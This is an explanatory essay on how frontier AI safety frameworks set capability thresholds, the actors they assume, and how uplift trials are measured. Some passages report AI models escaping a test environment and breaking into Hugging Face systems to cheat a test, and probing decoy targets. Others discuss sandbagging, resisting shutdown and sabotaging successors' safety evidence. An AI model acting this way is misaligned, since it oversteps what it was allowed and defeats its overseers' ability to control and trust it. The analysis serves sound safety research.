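# The AI system as the actor in capability thresholds

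## What a capability threshold is and who it assumes will act

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which an AI model's developer commits to put specified safeguards in place or to halt. The companies that train the most capable models, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Amazon, publish their thresholds in documents called frontier safety frameworks. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the leading companies promised at an international AI summit in Seoul in 2024 to set out in advance which risks they would treat as intolerable without mitigation. It also cites a count by the research organisation METR, which found capability thresholds in nine of twelve published policies.

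Capability thresholds use what a model can do as a proxy for the risk it poses. A model that can write attack software does little damage if only a few vetted defenders can use it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, acknowledges in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) that capabilities are an indirect proxy, though a closer one than the amount of computing used in training. Some developers start from the outcome instead, as Google DeepMind does with a cyber threshold that depends on how much extra harm to expect from the model. OpenAI's cyber thresholds depend on what the model can do, and Anterola and colleagues point out that one model could reach the lower of these without reaching Google DeepMind's.

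### The parts of a threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets High and Critical thresholds in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The table paraphrases two of these thresholds and breaks each into its parts.

| Part | High, biology and chemistry | Critical, cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | More frequent terror attacks with known biological or chemical agents | Catastrophe through hacked military systems, industrial systems or OpenAI's own infrastructure |
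| Actor | A "novice" with a basic relevant technical background | Nobody in particular; at most, someone who supplies a goal |
| Ability | Meaningful help in creating a known threat | Finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human intervention, or carrying out novel attacks from a stated goal |
| Baseline | Unlimited use of the tools of 2021 | None in the threshold itself |
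| Response | Security controls, and safeguards against misuse before outside release | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |

Capability thresholds cover only very large harms. OpenAI defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so a model that helps with ordinary credit-card fraud does not cross a threshold by doing so.

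The baseline is what a person could already do without the model. Without a baseline, the developer has to count against the model every fact that a search engine also returns. Developers set it differently. OpenAI set its biology baseline at 2021, while many other developers compare a new model with AI models already on the market. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), from Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, warns that comparing with existing models gradually normalises risks that ought to be intolerable, since each release adds only a little to the last. *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the industry's Frontier Model Forum, lists the choice of baseline as an open question. OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold has no baseline, but OpenAI applies something similar earlier, when it decides which areas to track.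 The harm must be one that existing tools could not cause at that scale, at that cost or when used by that actor.

A High model needs safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, and a Critical model also needs them during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, reviews test scores along with other evidence and makes a recommendation.

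A developer can also leave out most of these parts. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes that the whole industry share thresholds based largely on perplexity (a measure of how well a model predicts text), along with other evaluations. A perplexity threshold includes an ability and a response, but no particular harm or actor.

### The actor as an assumption

A developer can't tell from a model who will act with it, so it has to assume an actor, and different developers assume different ones. For its cyber threshold, Amazon assumed a moderately skilled attacker, roughly someone with an undergraduate's grasp of the subject. Microsoft assumed an attacker of low to medium skill for its High level. Jackson and colleagues, who compare the two, complain that thresholds often don't specify whether a novice or an expert is using the model, and that companies may underestimate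 the risk if they test without an expert.

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, uses an analogy that helps explain why the choice of actor matters so much. The harmful outcome lies behind a gate at some height. Each actor has a ladder, already partly built from skill, money, equipment and access, and the model adds rungs. The same few rungs can get a well-equipped state through the gate but leave a beginner near the ground.

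Most of these thresholds still assume that people will carry out the harm. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, advises companies assessing cyber threats to lay out the sequence of steps that "a threat actor must take". A threat actor is the person, group or state that a threshold assumes will attempt the harm. But the steps in a break-in are much the same if an AI system takes them itself. OpenAI allowed for this in a single sentence in 2025, which says that its thresholds cover both what a system "might be able to help someone do" and what it "might be able to do on its own". CSIS similarly wants evaluators to find out what a model enables an actor "or, in some cases, itself" to accomplish.

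### Assisted, delegated and undirected harm

Take a break-in at a mid-sized company, in which an intruder gets into the network and copies the customer records.

In assisted harm, a person does the work and the model helps. For example, someone breaking into a computer system asks a chatbot to explain an error message or draft some code, then decides what to do with the answer and types the next command. Without the chatbot, the intruder would work more slowly or give up. Uplift is how much more likely, faster or cheaper success becomes with the model than without it.

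In delegated harm, a person sets a harmful goal and the model carries it out. The model runs as an agent, with software connecting it to tools such as a command line and a web browser. The software executes each command the model produces and returns the result, which the model uses to produce the next command. This can continue for hundreds of steps. The person directing the agent, skilled or not, is called the operator. For example, an operator might tell the agent to get a company's customer records, then wait while it works.

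In undirected harm, the model causes harm that no person asked for. Suppose an employee of an unrelated firm tells an agent to compile a market report by Friday. The figures it lacks are in the company's customer database, so the agent breaks into the company's network and copies them. The employee only wanted a report, so nobody in this version is an attacker in the usual sense.

Real operations often fall between assisted and delegated harm. Jackson and colleagues describe two that the AI company Anthropic reported in 2025. In one, a criminal with limited technical skills used a coding agent to extort 17 organisations within a month, and stayed heavily involved in directing it. In the other, a Chinese state-sponsored group left 80 to 90% of the tactical work to the AI.

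The difference between helping and doing also shows up in estimates of risk. Anterola and colleagues, who define misuse as an AI system assisting a human actor, calculate the expected yearly harm from one type of attack as

E[H] = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts in a year, P the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h the harm from each success. They work this out with AI and without it, and the difference is the harm that AI adds. Some invented figures show how it behaves. Let there be 200 attempts a year, a success rate of 5% and damage of $2 million per success, which comes to $20 million. If a chatbot doubles the success rate, the total rises to $40 million. If agents instead leave the success rate where it was but make attempts so easy that there are 2,000 of them, the total is $200 million. Assistance can raise N as well, by drawing in people who would not otherwise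 have tried. Delegation, though, loosens the tie between the number of attacks and the number of people able to carry one out.

The calculation fits undirected harm badly. In the fuller version of their equation, Anterola and colleagues treat AI-enabled attack volume as a multiple of the volume that exists without AI. Without AI, there are no break-ins by agents trying to find figures for a market report, so N is zero, and so is any multiple of it. This is not a mistake, because they confined the equation to misuse. But a developer cannot cover undirected harm by putting larger numbers into a model of human attackers.

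### Doing the work and choosing the goal

People use the word "autonomous" to describe both who does the work and who chose the goal. OpenAI's framework uses it in both senses, one page apart. OpenAI first distinguishes a malicious user from a misaligned model (one that does not behave as its developers and users intended), and writes that the misaligned model "autonomously causes the harm", meaning that nobody asked it to. On the next page, OpenAI lists a model's inability to carry out tasks autonomously among the possible grounds for considering it safe, and here the word refers to who does the work.

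The delegated break-in is autonomous only in the sense that the agent did all the work, since a person ordered it. OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold also concerns who does the work. In it, "without human intervention" describes how the model finds and exploits flaws, and the alternative condition, an attack from "only a high level desired goal", implies that the model was given the goal. OpenAI's wording for another ability, Long-range Autonomy, is more ambiguous. There, a model carries out a long series of harmful actions "without being directed by a human", which could mean that nobody supervised the steps or that nobody wanted the result. For a third ability, a model's capacity to survive, copy itself and acquire resources, OpenAI stated both possibilities: "explicitly instructed, or at its own initiative".

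A model chooses a goal, in the sense used here, if no person instructed it to pursue the harmful aim or take the harmful step, whether or not the model wants anything. Almost every agent is working on a task that a person set, so the classification depends on whether anyone asked for the harm itself. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into systems at Hugging Face, another AI company, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. CSIS remarks that humans may have supplied the underlying objectives, and people did set the test. But by OpenAI's account nobody had asked for a break-in at Hugging Face, so it counts as undirected harm. Harm is also undirected if an agent tricks an employee into doing part of the work, because the employee helped without asking for the harm.

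The two questions need separate answers because the safeguards differ. A developer can train a model to refuse harmful requests, monitor accounts for misuse and vet its customers. These measures target people with bad intentions, and the employee who wanted a market report would pass every check. For a misaligned model, OpenAI lists other protections, such as oversight of the model's actions and limits on what it is allowed to access.

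### Capability and propensity

Capability is what a model can do. Propensity is how often it takes a given kind of action when it could.

For assisted and delegated harm, a developer can largely rely on measuring capability, because a person supplies the intention and the threat model already assumes the worst of that person. Capability is hard to measure, because poor tools or frequent refusals make a model look weaker than it is. Testers use elicitation to bring out its full ability. OpenAI says that it tests with the strongest settings, the best available supporting software and a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds. The aim is to approximate what the adversary in the threat model could extract. OpenAI treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model can do, because people keep finding better ways to use a model after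 its release.

Undirected harm also depends on propensity. A model that could break into the company's network but never does so unasked is dangerous only if someone misuses it, while one that does so in even a small share of ordinary tasks is dangerous whoever uses it. Capability and propensity can move in opposite directions from one model to the next. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the new model GPT-6 Astra was more capable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol at identifying vulnerabilities and developing exploits. OpenAI then gave both models very hard exploit-writing tasks in a simulated environment with decoy targets outside the assignment. Sol tried to access the decoys in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. These are OpenAI's own figures, from a test modelled on one known incident, and Astra may behave differently on other kinds of task.

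The thresholds in OpenAI's three tracked areas concern only capability. The framework's definitions include propensity in only two areas, both of which OpenAI marked for further research: sandbagging, where a model performs differently in tests than in real use, and undermining safeguards.

### The first model at the Critical cyber level

The question of who acts became a practical one in 2026. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical cyber level, and it paused internal work with the model that did not yet meet stricter security controls. On 1 September it named Astra its first model at that level. OpenAI's plain-language explanation was that Astra, given suitable tools and access, can find previously unknown flaws in a wide range of well-defended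 software and turn them into working attacks, all "without a person guiding each step". This explanation does not involve a novice or an expert. OpenAI said that its safeguards now had to cover both malicious users and harmful actions by the model when there is no malicious user.

In its 2025 framework, OpenAI said it expected to update the document before any of its models became Critical. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it promised a revision that would better reflect future models, but two weeks later it judged Astra by the 2025 definition.

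## Measuring how much a model helps a person

Developers who set a threshold for assisted harm have to measure how much the model helps. They do this with an uplift study, which works much like a drug trial. Researchers recruit people with a chosen skill level and split them into two groups. Both groups attempt the same task, one with the model and the other with only the baseline tools. Graders, who ideally don't know who had the model, score the results, and the uplift is the difference between the two groups' scores.

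People who use a model can also do worse than people who don't, since its confident mistakes can waste their time. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main label partly because the word implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support.

### Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4

The Future of Life Institute's table *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) covers seven AI developers and lists such a trial only for Anthropic. Anthropic describes the trial in the system card, or safety report, that it published with Claude Opus 4 in 2025. The task was to draft a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon.

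Anthropic hired participants through two contractors, in groups of eight to ten, and gave them up to two days. The control group had basic internet resources. The other groups could also use Claude Opus 4 or Claude Sonnet 4 with safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte then graded the plans against a detailed rubric covering the key steps.

The control group scored 25% on average, the group with Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and the group with Opus 4 scored 63%. There are two simple ways to turn such results into an uplift. If P₀ is the chance of success without the model and P₁ the chance with it, then

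ratio = P₁ / P₀

difference = P₁ − P₀

Anthropic used the average scores instead of the probabilities and reported ratios of 2.53 for Opus 4 and 1.70 for Sonnet 4. The average scores differed by 38 and 17 percentage points, respectively.

The ratio of success rates and the difference between them can rank models in opposite orders. If 1,000 people each attempt an attack, a model that raises their success rate from 0.1% to 1% multiplies it by 10 and causes nine additional successes. A model that raises it from 40% to 80% only doubles it but causes 400 additional successes. The ratio measures how much worse an existing problem gets, and multiplying the difference by the number of attempts gives the number of additional successful attacks.

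However, the 2.53 ratio measures how much better the plans scored on a rubric, not how much more likely they were to succeed. Every participant in Anthropic's trial made critical errors, with or without Claude, so if Deloitte had counted only plans free of them, both groups would have scored zero and there would have been no ratio to report. Anthropic acknowledges that it is unsure how uplift in a test translates into uplift in the world.

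### Why the ratio has a ceiling

Anthropic's threat analysis put the point of significant additional risk at an uplift of 5 times, or a "raw uplift" of 0.8. It treated anything up to 2.8 times as acceptable. No model could have reached the upper line in this trial. Scores stop at 100%, so

P₁ / P₀ ≤ 1 / P₀

The ratio can't exceed 1/P₀, so it can reach 5 only if the control group scores 20% or less. Anthropic's control group scored 25%, so the ratio would have been only 4 even if every participant with Claude had written a perfect plan. If "raw uplift" means the difference between the scores, the alternative threshold couldn't be reached either, because the difference could be at most 0.75.

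| Control group's score | Highest possible ratio | Score needed for 5 times | Score needed for a difference of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 25% | 85% |
| 10% | 10 | 50% | 90% |
| 20% | 5 | 100% | 100% |
| 25% | 4 | 125% | 105% |
| 40% | 2.5 | 200% | 120% |

If the control group scores below 20%, the group with the model reaches five times the control score before it leads by 80 percentage points, so the second threshold never matters. Above 20%, no model can cross either threshold, however dangerous it is, because the group using it would have to score more than 100%.

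The problem comes from using a similar threshold in two different settings. Hardly anyone who tries to make a biological weapon succeeds, so in the real world P₀ is tiny and a fivefold increase is easy to imagine. Anthropic applied a similar threshold to a written test, which gives partial marks for plans that would fail, and regarded this as the conservative choice. But anyone with an internet connection could already get a quarter of the marks, so a model could raise their score at most fourfold.

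Opus 4 could have crossed the lower line, an uplift of 2.8 times, by scoring above 70%. It scored 63%. That was acceptable by Anthropic's numbers, but Anthropic judged the result too close to rule out the need for AI Safety Level 3, its name for a stricter set of safeguards. The caution was justified because the groups were so small. Anthropic gives the control score as 25% plus or minus 13 points. With a control score of 12%, the same 63% would have meant an uplift of more than 5 times, and with 38%, an uplift of 1.7 times. If the control score had been above 36%, the lower line would also have been impossible to cross, even with a perfect score, and every model would have counted as acceptable.

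Researchers can avoid the ceiling by comparing odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

odds ratio = [P₁ / (1 − P₁)] / [P₀ / (1 − P₀)]

The odds ratio has no upper limit, since the odds keep growing as P₁ approaches 100%. If Anthropic's scores were probabilities, the odds ratio for Opus 4 would be about 5.1. The same result would then be just over a threshold of 5 as an odds ratio, but only about half of it as a ratio of probabilities.

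*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that novices with large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet. The 4.16 is an odds ratio, which readers can easily mistake for a ratio of accuracy rates. Accuracy rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, which is roughly three and a half times as high.

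### From the screen to the laboratory

The novices in that study worked on biology problems at a computer, for up to 13 hours on the longest tasks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) instead tested novices on work done by hand. The 153 novices, recruited around Boston, were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of practice in the main techniques. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to a group with AI models and 76 to a group with only the internet.

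Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone in a laboratory, in four-hour sessions, on five tasks that together imitate building a virus from its genetic sequence. Their only training was in safety rules and a short course on using AI. They had to choose the right materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. The group with AI could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

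The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), against five of the 76 without (6.6%). The rate with AI was 1.4 percentage points lower, a ratio of 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). The trial therefore gives no evidence that the models helped people finish, but its result is also compatible with a model more than doubling their chances. With three more successes in the AI group, the ratio would have been about 1.4.

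A low control score leaves a ratio plenty of room to rise, but it also makes the ratio very unstable because so few people succeed. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

After the trial, the researchers combined all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and put the probability of any benefit at 85.5%. The interval is too wide to settle whether the models helped, but it makes a fivefold effect on a typical task unlikely for these models and these users.

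The difference between the groups was clearer in their partial progress. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher success rate at 21 of them. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. A threshold based only on finished products would miss this help, and a persistent attacker has more than the study's eight weeks to finish.

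Hong and colleagues tested models of the same generation as those in Zhang and colleagues' study, which included OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4. Models of this generation more than tripled novices' accuracy on screen but had no detectable effect on whether they finished the work in the laboratory. Hong and colleagues describe several reasons for the laboratory result. The models often got genetic sequences and materials wrong in the DNA task, and the participants may not have known enough to notice. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. People who used the models more did not succeed more often at cell culture. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which sets out how to design such trials, recommends that researchers watch participants directly, because problems are likely to arise in how AI, people and equipment interact.

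These results cover only people who typed questions into mid-2025 chat models and then carried out every step themselves. Hong and colleagues warn against using their figures to estimate the worst case, or what happens when developers add better tools or automate laboratory work.

### Choosing the baseline

Measured uplift depends as much on the control group's tools as on the model. Zhang and colleagues showed this unintentionally when they gave both groups the published paper describing the method behind a virology design problem, one of their eight sets of tasks. The AI group lost its advantage there, scoring 0.534 against the control group's 0.582. They suspect that the paper provided most of the help the models would otherwise have given, although they had also left a required part of the instructions out of the participants' version.

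Anthropic justified an internet baseline by arguing that researchers should compare AI with the most easily accessible alternative. In 2025 that was arguably still a search engine. For someone deciding whether to use a new model today, the alternative is more likely to be last year's model, so the same reasoning now leads to a baseline that includes AI.

A developer can instead freeze the baseline at a date before AI was very useful, as OpenAI did with 2021. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4 used the tools available in 2023 as its baseline. Researchers can't give participants the internet of 2021, so in practice the control group gets today's internet without AI. Even this is getting harder to do. Hong and colleagues blocked AI at both the device and network level, including AI summaries in search results, but four people in the control group still reported using AI occasionally.

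A model's measured effect can depend heavily on which tools the control group uses. Suppose that 4% of novices complete a cyberattack with the tools of 2021, 40% with an agent already on the market, and 50% with a new agent. Compared with the 2021 tools, the new agent multiplies the success rate by 12.5 and raises it by 46 percentage points. Compared with the existing agent, it multiplies the rate by 1.25 and raises it by 10 points. If 40% of the control group succeeds, even a model that helped every novice succeed would multiply the rate by only 2.5, so no model could reach a threshold of 5 times.

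The drift that Jackson and colleagues warn about can build up quickly. If eight releases in a row each raise the success rate by a quarter of its previous value, a rate of 10% becomes almost 60%. In a milder case from Anthropic's own trial, the group with Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the internet group but only 1.5 times as high as the group with Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released alongside Opus 4.

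There is still a reasonable argument for the moving baseline, which is that a developer needs to know how much good its safeguards would do. If anyone can already download an agent that succeeds 40% of the time, withholding a new one that succeeds 50% of the time prevents only the additional 10 percentage points. A frozen baseline measures how dangerous the ability is, and that danger does not shrink because a competitor's model had the ability first.

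On paper, OpenAI's threshold stays fixed, so a model remains above it even if the whole industry has passed it. A separate clause on marginal risk deals with other developers. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm that another company has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, it may adjust the safeguards it requires of itself. It must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other company's. OpenAI's safeguards can still loosen with each such release, which is the drift that a fixed baseline was supposed to prevent.

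### When the agent does the whole task

In all these trials a participant did the task with a model's help. Suppose that the participants hand it to an agent instead. Their success rate becomes

P₁ = a + c

where a is the agent's success rate when left alone and c is the average change that people cause by intervening, which can be negative. If they simply wait, c is zero and the treatment group measures the agent and nothing else. Recruiting people is then an expensive and imprecise way to find a. For an agent that succeeds half the time, ten participants give an estimate with a standard error of about 16 points. A hundred runs without any participants bring it down to 5.

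Skill would then affect only the control group's success rate. The agent's ratio is 25 compared with novices who succeed 2% of the time alone, and 1.25 compared with experts who succeed 40% of the time. The ratios still show who gains the most, but a novice and an expert who each launch the agent are equally likely to succeed. The same agent on the same target would far exceed a threshold defined for novices but might not reach one defined for experts.

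People do intervene, of course, and the evidence on whether they improve matters is mixed.

| Test | People with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues: molecular biology questions | 0.253 | 0.492 |
| Zhang and colleagues: LAB-Bench, on laboratory research | 0.422 | 0.605 |
| Zhang and colleagues: human pathogen questions | 0.413 | 0.411 (average model) |
| Zhang and colleagues: Humanity's Last Exam | 0.278 | 0.211 (best model) |
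| Anthropic: critical failures in a virology protocol (fewer is better) | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| Tang and colleagues: points in a hacking contest | 5,700 | 4,900 |

In Zhang and colleagues' study, novices using the models usually did worse than the models alone, even though they had several models, a web browser and hours to work. They did better when they deferred to the models more. The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, but the researchers stopped collecting data on it early because a few participants had found some of its questions posted online. Its result is therefore poor evidence that the novices added something of their own.

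The closest study to a trial with agents comes from cybersecurity. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) studied a 24-hour university contest in which players earned points by breaking into deliberately vulnerable systems. Forty-one of the 95 contestants took part in the study and had an AI chat assistant. As time ran short, many went from asking it for bits of help to handing it entire challenges. Tang and colleagues conclude that poor prompts and missing context often limited participants more than the model's reasoning did.

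Tang and colleagues also ran autonomous agents on the same 17 challenges. The best agent solved 12 and scored 4,900 points, enough for second place, for about $96. The result depended heavily on the software around the model. With the same Claude model, one agent solved 12 challenges and another three. So even *a*, the success rate of the AI alone, partly measures how well someone built the agent.

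The agent's developers then retried the five challenges it had failed, this time with a person watching. They solved two more, and the total of 5,700 points would have won the contest. In one of the two, the agent had used up its budget trying to open a program that needed a screen on a machine without one. A person experienced in reverse engineering told it to read the code instead. A few hints from an expert can therefore help an agent solve challenges it failed alone. But the result doesn't show that intervening helps on average, because people stepped in only where the agent had already failed and so could not make the score worse. It also provides little evidence about novices.

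Other cyber studies have no one, or almost no one, in one of the groups needed for a full comparison. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) compared agents with ten professionals looking for weaknesses in a university's live systems, so it covers AI alone and people alone but not people using AI. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) gave a newcomer an agent framework and compared the results with those of 29 contestants from the year before. Because it had only one main participant, it cannot separate the agent's effect from that person's talent.

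The most direct comparison comes from Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Biologists with PhD-level training had 16 hours to write a protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Six had only the internet, ten had the older Claude Opus 4.6 and twelve had Mythos Preview. Anthropic also ran Mythos Preview five times as an agent, without a biologist. Graders checked each protocol for 18 possible critical failures, each enough to make the procedure fail. The biologists with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, and the agent averaged 4.0.

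So highly trained people added nothing measurable on average. But the samples were tiny, and the agent had more tools than the biologists did, so the comparison did not fully isolate the effect of adding a person. The best protocol from a biologist with Mythos Preview had two critical failures, while the agent's had between three and five. A developer worried about the most capable attackers should consider that best case as well as the average. In a related trial, where biologists planned catastrophic scenarios, graders saw participants propose ideas that could not work and the model elaborate on them without objecting, which is one way people can make a model's results worse.

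Anthropic also switched from a relative threshold to an absolute one. For the virology protocol, it would have considered the result notable if the group with the model averaged fewer than 1.8 critical failures, regardless of how the control group did. This threshold has no ceiling problem, and Anthropic could apply it unchanged to an agent working alone, but it doesn't measure how much the model helped anyone.

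## How company frameworks and laws describe harm done by the model

An absolute threshold works for an agent acting on its own only if it defines "on its own". OpenAI wrote "without human intervention", California's legislators wrote "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", and a group of scientists who met in Beijing in 2024 wrote "autonomously". These phrases allow different amounts of human involvement. The texts also differ in how well defended the target must be and in whether an attack must be new or very large to count.

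### OpenAI's High and Critical cyber thresholds

Under OpenAI's 2025 definition, a model reaches High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations. It can do so by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" (fairly well defended) targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws useful in real operations. To reach Critical, a model must either find and exploit zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maker) in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or carry out new strategies against hardened targets when given "only a high level desired goal".

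OpenAI's High threshold already covers attacks that a model runs from end to end, so autonomy does not separate it from Critical, which adds harder targets and novelty. An agent that breaks into hundreds of ordinary companies on its own with well-known techniques is High. It would stay at High even if the companies were well defended, because it would have used neither a new strategy nor an unknown flaw. OpenAI's reason is that novel operations "generally pose the most serious threat" because they are unpredictable and scarce. This is plausible for an attack on a power grid but less convincing for total damage, since a cheap agent could do a lot of harm by using old techniques on companies that are slow to install updates.

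The wording of High is loose in another way. OpenAI wrote that a model removes bottlenecks "including by" automating attacks, so automation may be only one example. On this reading, a model that wrote flawless phishing emails in every language could reach High without automating any break-ins, because it would also remove a bottleneck.

In the first version of OpenAI's framework, from December 2023, a model could reach High by carrying out a complete operation from a detailed strategy that a person supplied. To reach Critical, it had to do so given only a goal, so the two levels differed in how much of the planning the person did. In 2025 OpenAI removed the detailed strategy from the definition of High, which had been the clearest statement of what a person still contributed.

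OpenAI has also paraphrased its thresholds in announcements, and the paraphrases don't quite match the framework. *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) defines High as the ability either to "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites, or to develop working zero-day exploits against well-defended systems. The assistance criterion is looser than the framework. A model that coaches a skilled intruder through a factory's network would qualify, even if the intruder typed every command. The exploit criterion is stricter, since the framework's High does not require the flaws to be unknown, and it is close to Critical.

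This made little difference at the time, because OpenAI announced in the same post that it would treat every new model as though it could reach High. Its models' success rate on a set of hacking challenges had risen from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November.

Paraphrases of Critical have also drifted. OpenAI's phrase for Astra was "without a person guiding each step", which still allows someone to intervene by correcting the model at every tenth step. The trade publication Help Net Security went further in *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), where the condition is "little or no human guidance" and the attacks must be sophisticated but need not be new.

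OpenAI did not announce which of the two Critical conditions Astra had met. The evidence in its September announcement is about exploits. In expert-led assessments, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and combined them into working attacks. This is relevant to the zero-day condition, although two systems may not count as "many". None of the tests described in the announcement was a complete attack on an organisation from a single stated goal.

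### Autonomy as a category of its own

In 2025 OpenAI divided Model Autonomy, a general category it used to track, into three. AI self-improvement became a tracked category. The other two, Long-range Autonomy and Autonomous Replication and Adaptation, became research categories, which have no levels and cannot by themselves halt a model's development.

For Long-range Autonomy, a model must be able to carry out, without direction, a long series of actions sufficient to cause one of the harms in OpenAI's High thresholds, such as a cyberattack. It must also be able to trick people where the plan depends on it.

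To meet OpenAI's conditions for Autonomous Replication and Adaptation, a model must be able to survive, copy itself, acquire resources, resist shutdown and commit illegal acts that add up to severe harm, all without using abilities that OpenAI tracks elsewhere. An agent that paid for its servers by hacking banks would therefore belong under cybersecurity, while one that paid for them through ordinary fraud could belong here.

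OpenAI explained that it had not worked out the threats from replication and Long-range Autonomy well enough to track them. It can make them tracked categories if research changes that, which is the only response it lists for replication. For Long-range Autonomy, it also requires a report on safeguards against misalignment whenever a model is High or Critical in a tracked category.

A model that can plan and execute a new attack on a hardened target, given only a goal, almost certainly has Long-range Autonomy. OpenAI will halt development over that ability when it appears in a cyberattack, but considers autonomy in general too poorly understood for a threshold. This is a little awkward, but there is a case for it, because a cyberattack has a target and a visible result that evaluators can test, and autonomy in general has neither. However, autonomy then matters only if the model also has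 one of the tracked skills. An agent that could run a blackmail campaign for months without supervision, but was mediocre at hacking, biology and AI research, would cross none of OpenAI's thresholds.

### Automating AI research

Thresholds for research automation concern the developer's own staff rather than an attacker. The fear is that AI will improve faster than people can manage its risks.

OpenAI defines its High threshold for self-improvement as uplift to its researchers. A model reaches it if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with what those researchers had in 2024. A model reaches the Critical threshold if it automates AI research entirely. OpenAI would accept either of two signs of this: an agent better than human research scientists, or a full generation of improvement (such as from its model o1 to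 o3) in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months.

Anthropic also has two conditions, either of which is enough. In the July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost. This is a substitution test, a threshold based on whether the model can replace a named kind of expert instead of how much it helps someone. Anthropic counts a cost as competitive if it is no more than five times the cost of the staff. If the staff cost $400 million a year, models that did all their work for $2 billion a year would still qualify. Anthropic did not specify whether executives could still decide what to study once the researchers were replaced.

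The alternative condition is that progress in AI speeds up to twice its normal rate, plausibly because of automation. Anthropic illustrates this with a year in which computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple, so that the effective amount of computing grows by a factor of

g = 3 × 3 = 9

Twice the rate of progress means two such years in one, so the factor becomes

g² = 9² = 81

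and not 18. On the same scale, OpenAI's fivefold speed-up would be 9⁵, or about 59,000. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI counts model generations instead of effective computing, but Anthropic's line is clearly the lower of the two. It also has more conditions attached. Progress has to be twice as fast as the fastest stretch of at least three model generations without much help from AI, and the trend has to look likely to accelerate further.

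Version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework, from February 2026, referred to AI that would "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Anthropic clarified this wording within weeks because, according to its version history, readers could take it to mean doubling each researcher's productivity (Anthropic, 2026). Researchers who are twice as productive do not necessarily make twice as much progress, for example if they are all waiting for the same computers.

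Anthropic also used to have a lower research threshold, for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. In early February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but said that ruling this out was becoming difficult and took more subjective judgement than it would like. The rewritten policy came into force two weeks later. The policy's current row on research has no entry-level threshold, although Anthropic says that earlier or more easily measured thresholds might be sensible.

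### Misaligned systems, and the missing cyber row

If a model had crossed the old entry-level threshold, Anthropic would have had to identify the most pressing risks from a model with misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them. Anthropic now attaches a similar requirement to a separate row on misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings.

A system falls under this row of Anthropic's table if people rely on it heavily, it has extensive access to sensitive assets, and it has a "moderate" capacity to pursue goals autonomously and by subterfuge. Together, these conditions must make it plausible that the system could carry out sabotage that substantially and irreversibly raises the odds of a later global catastrophe, even if the immediate harm is small. Anthropic's main example is an AI system inside an AI company that manipulates its successors' training or the evidence people use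 to judge whether those successors are safe.

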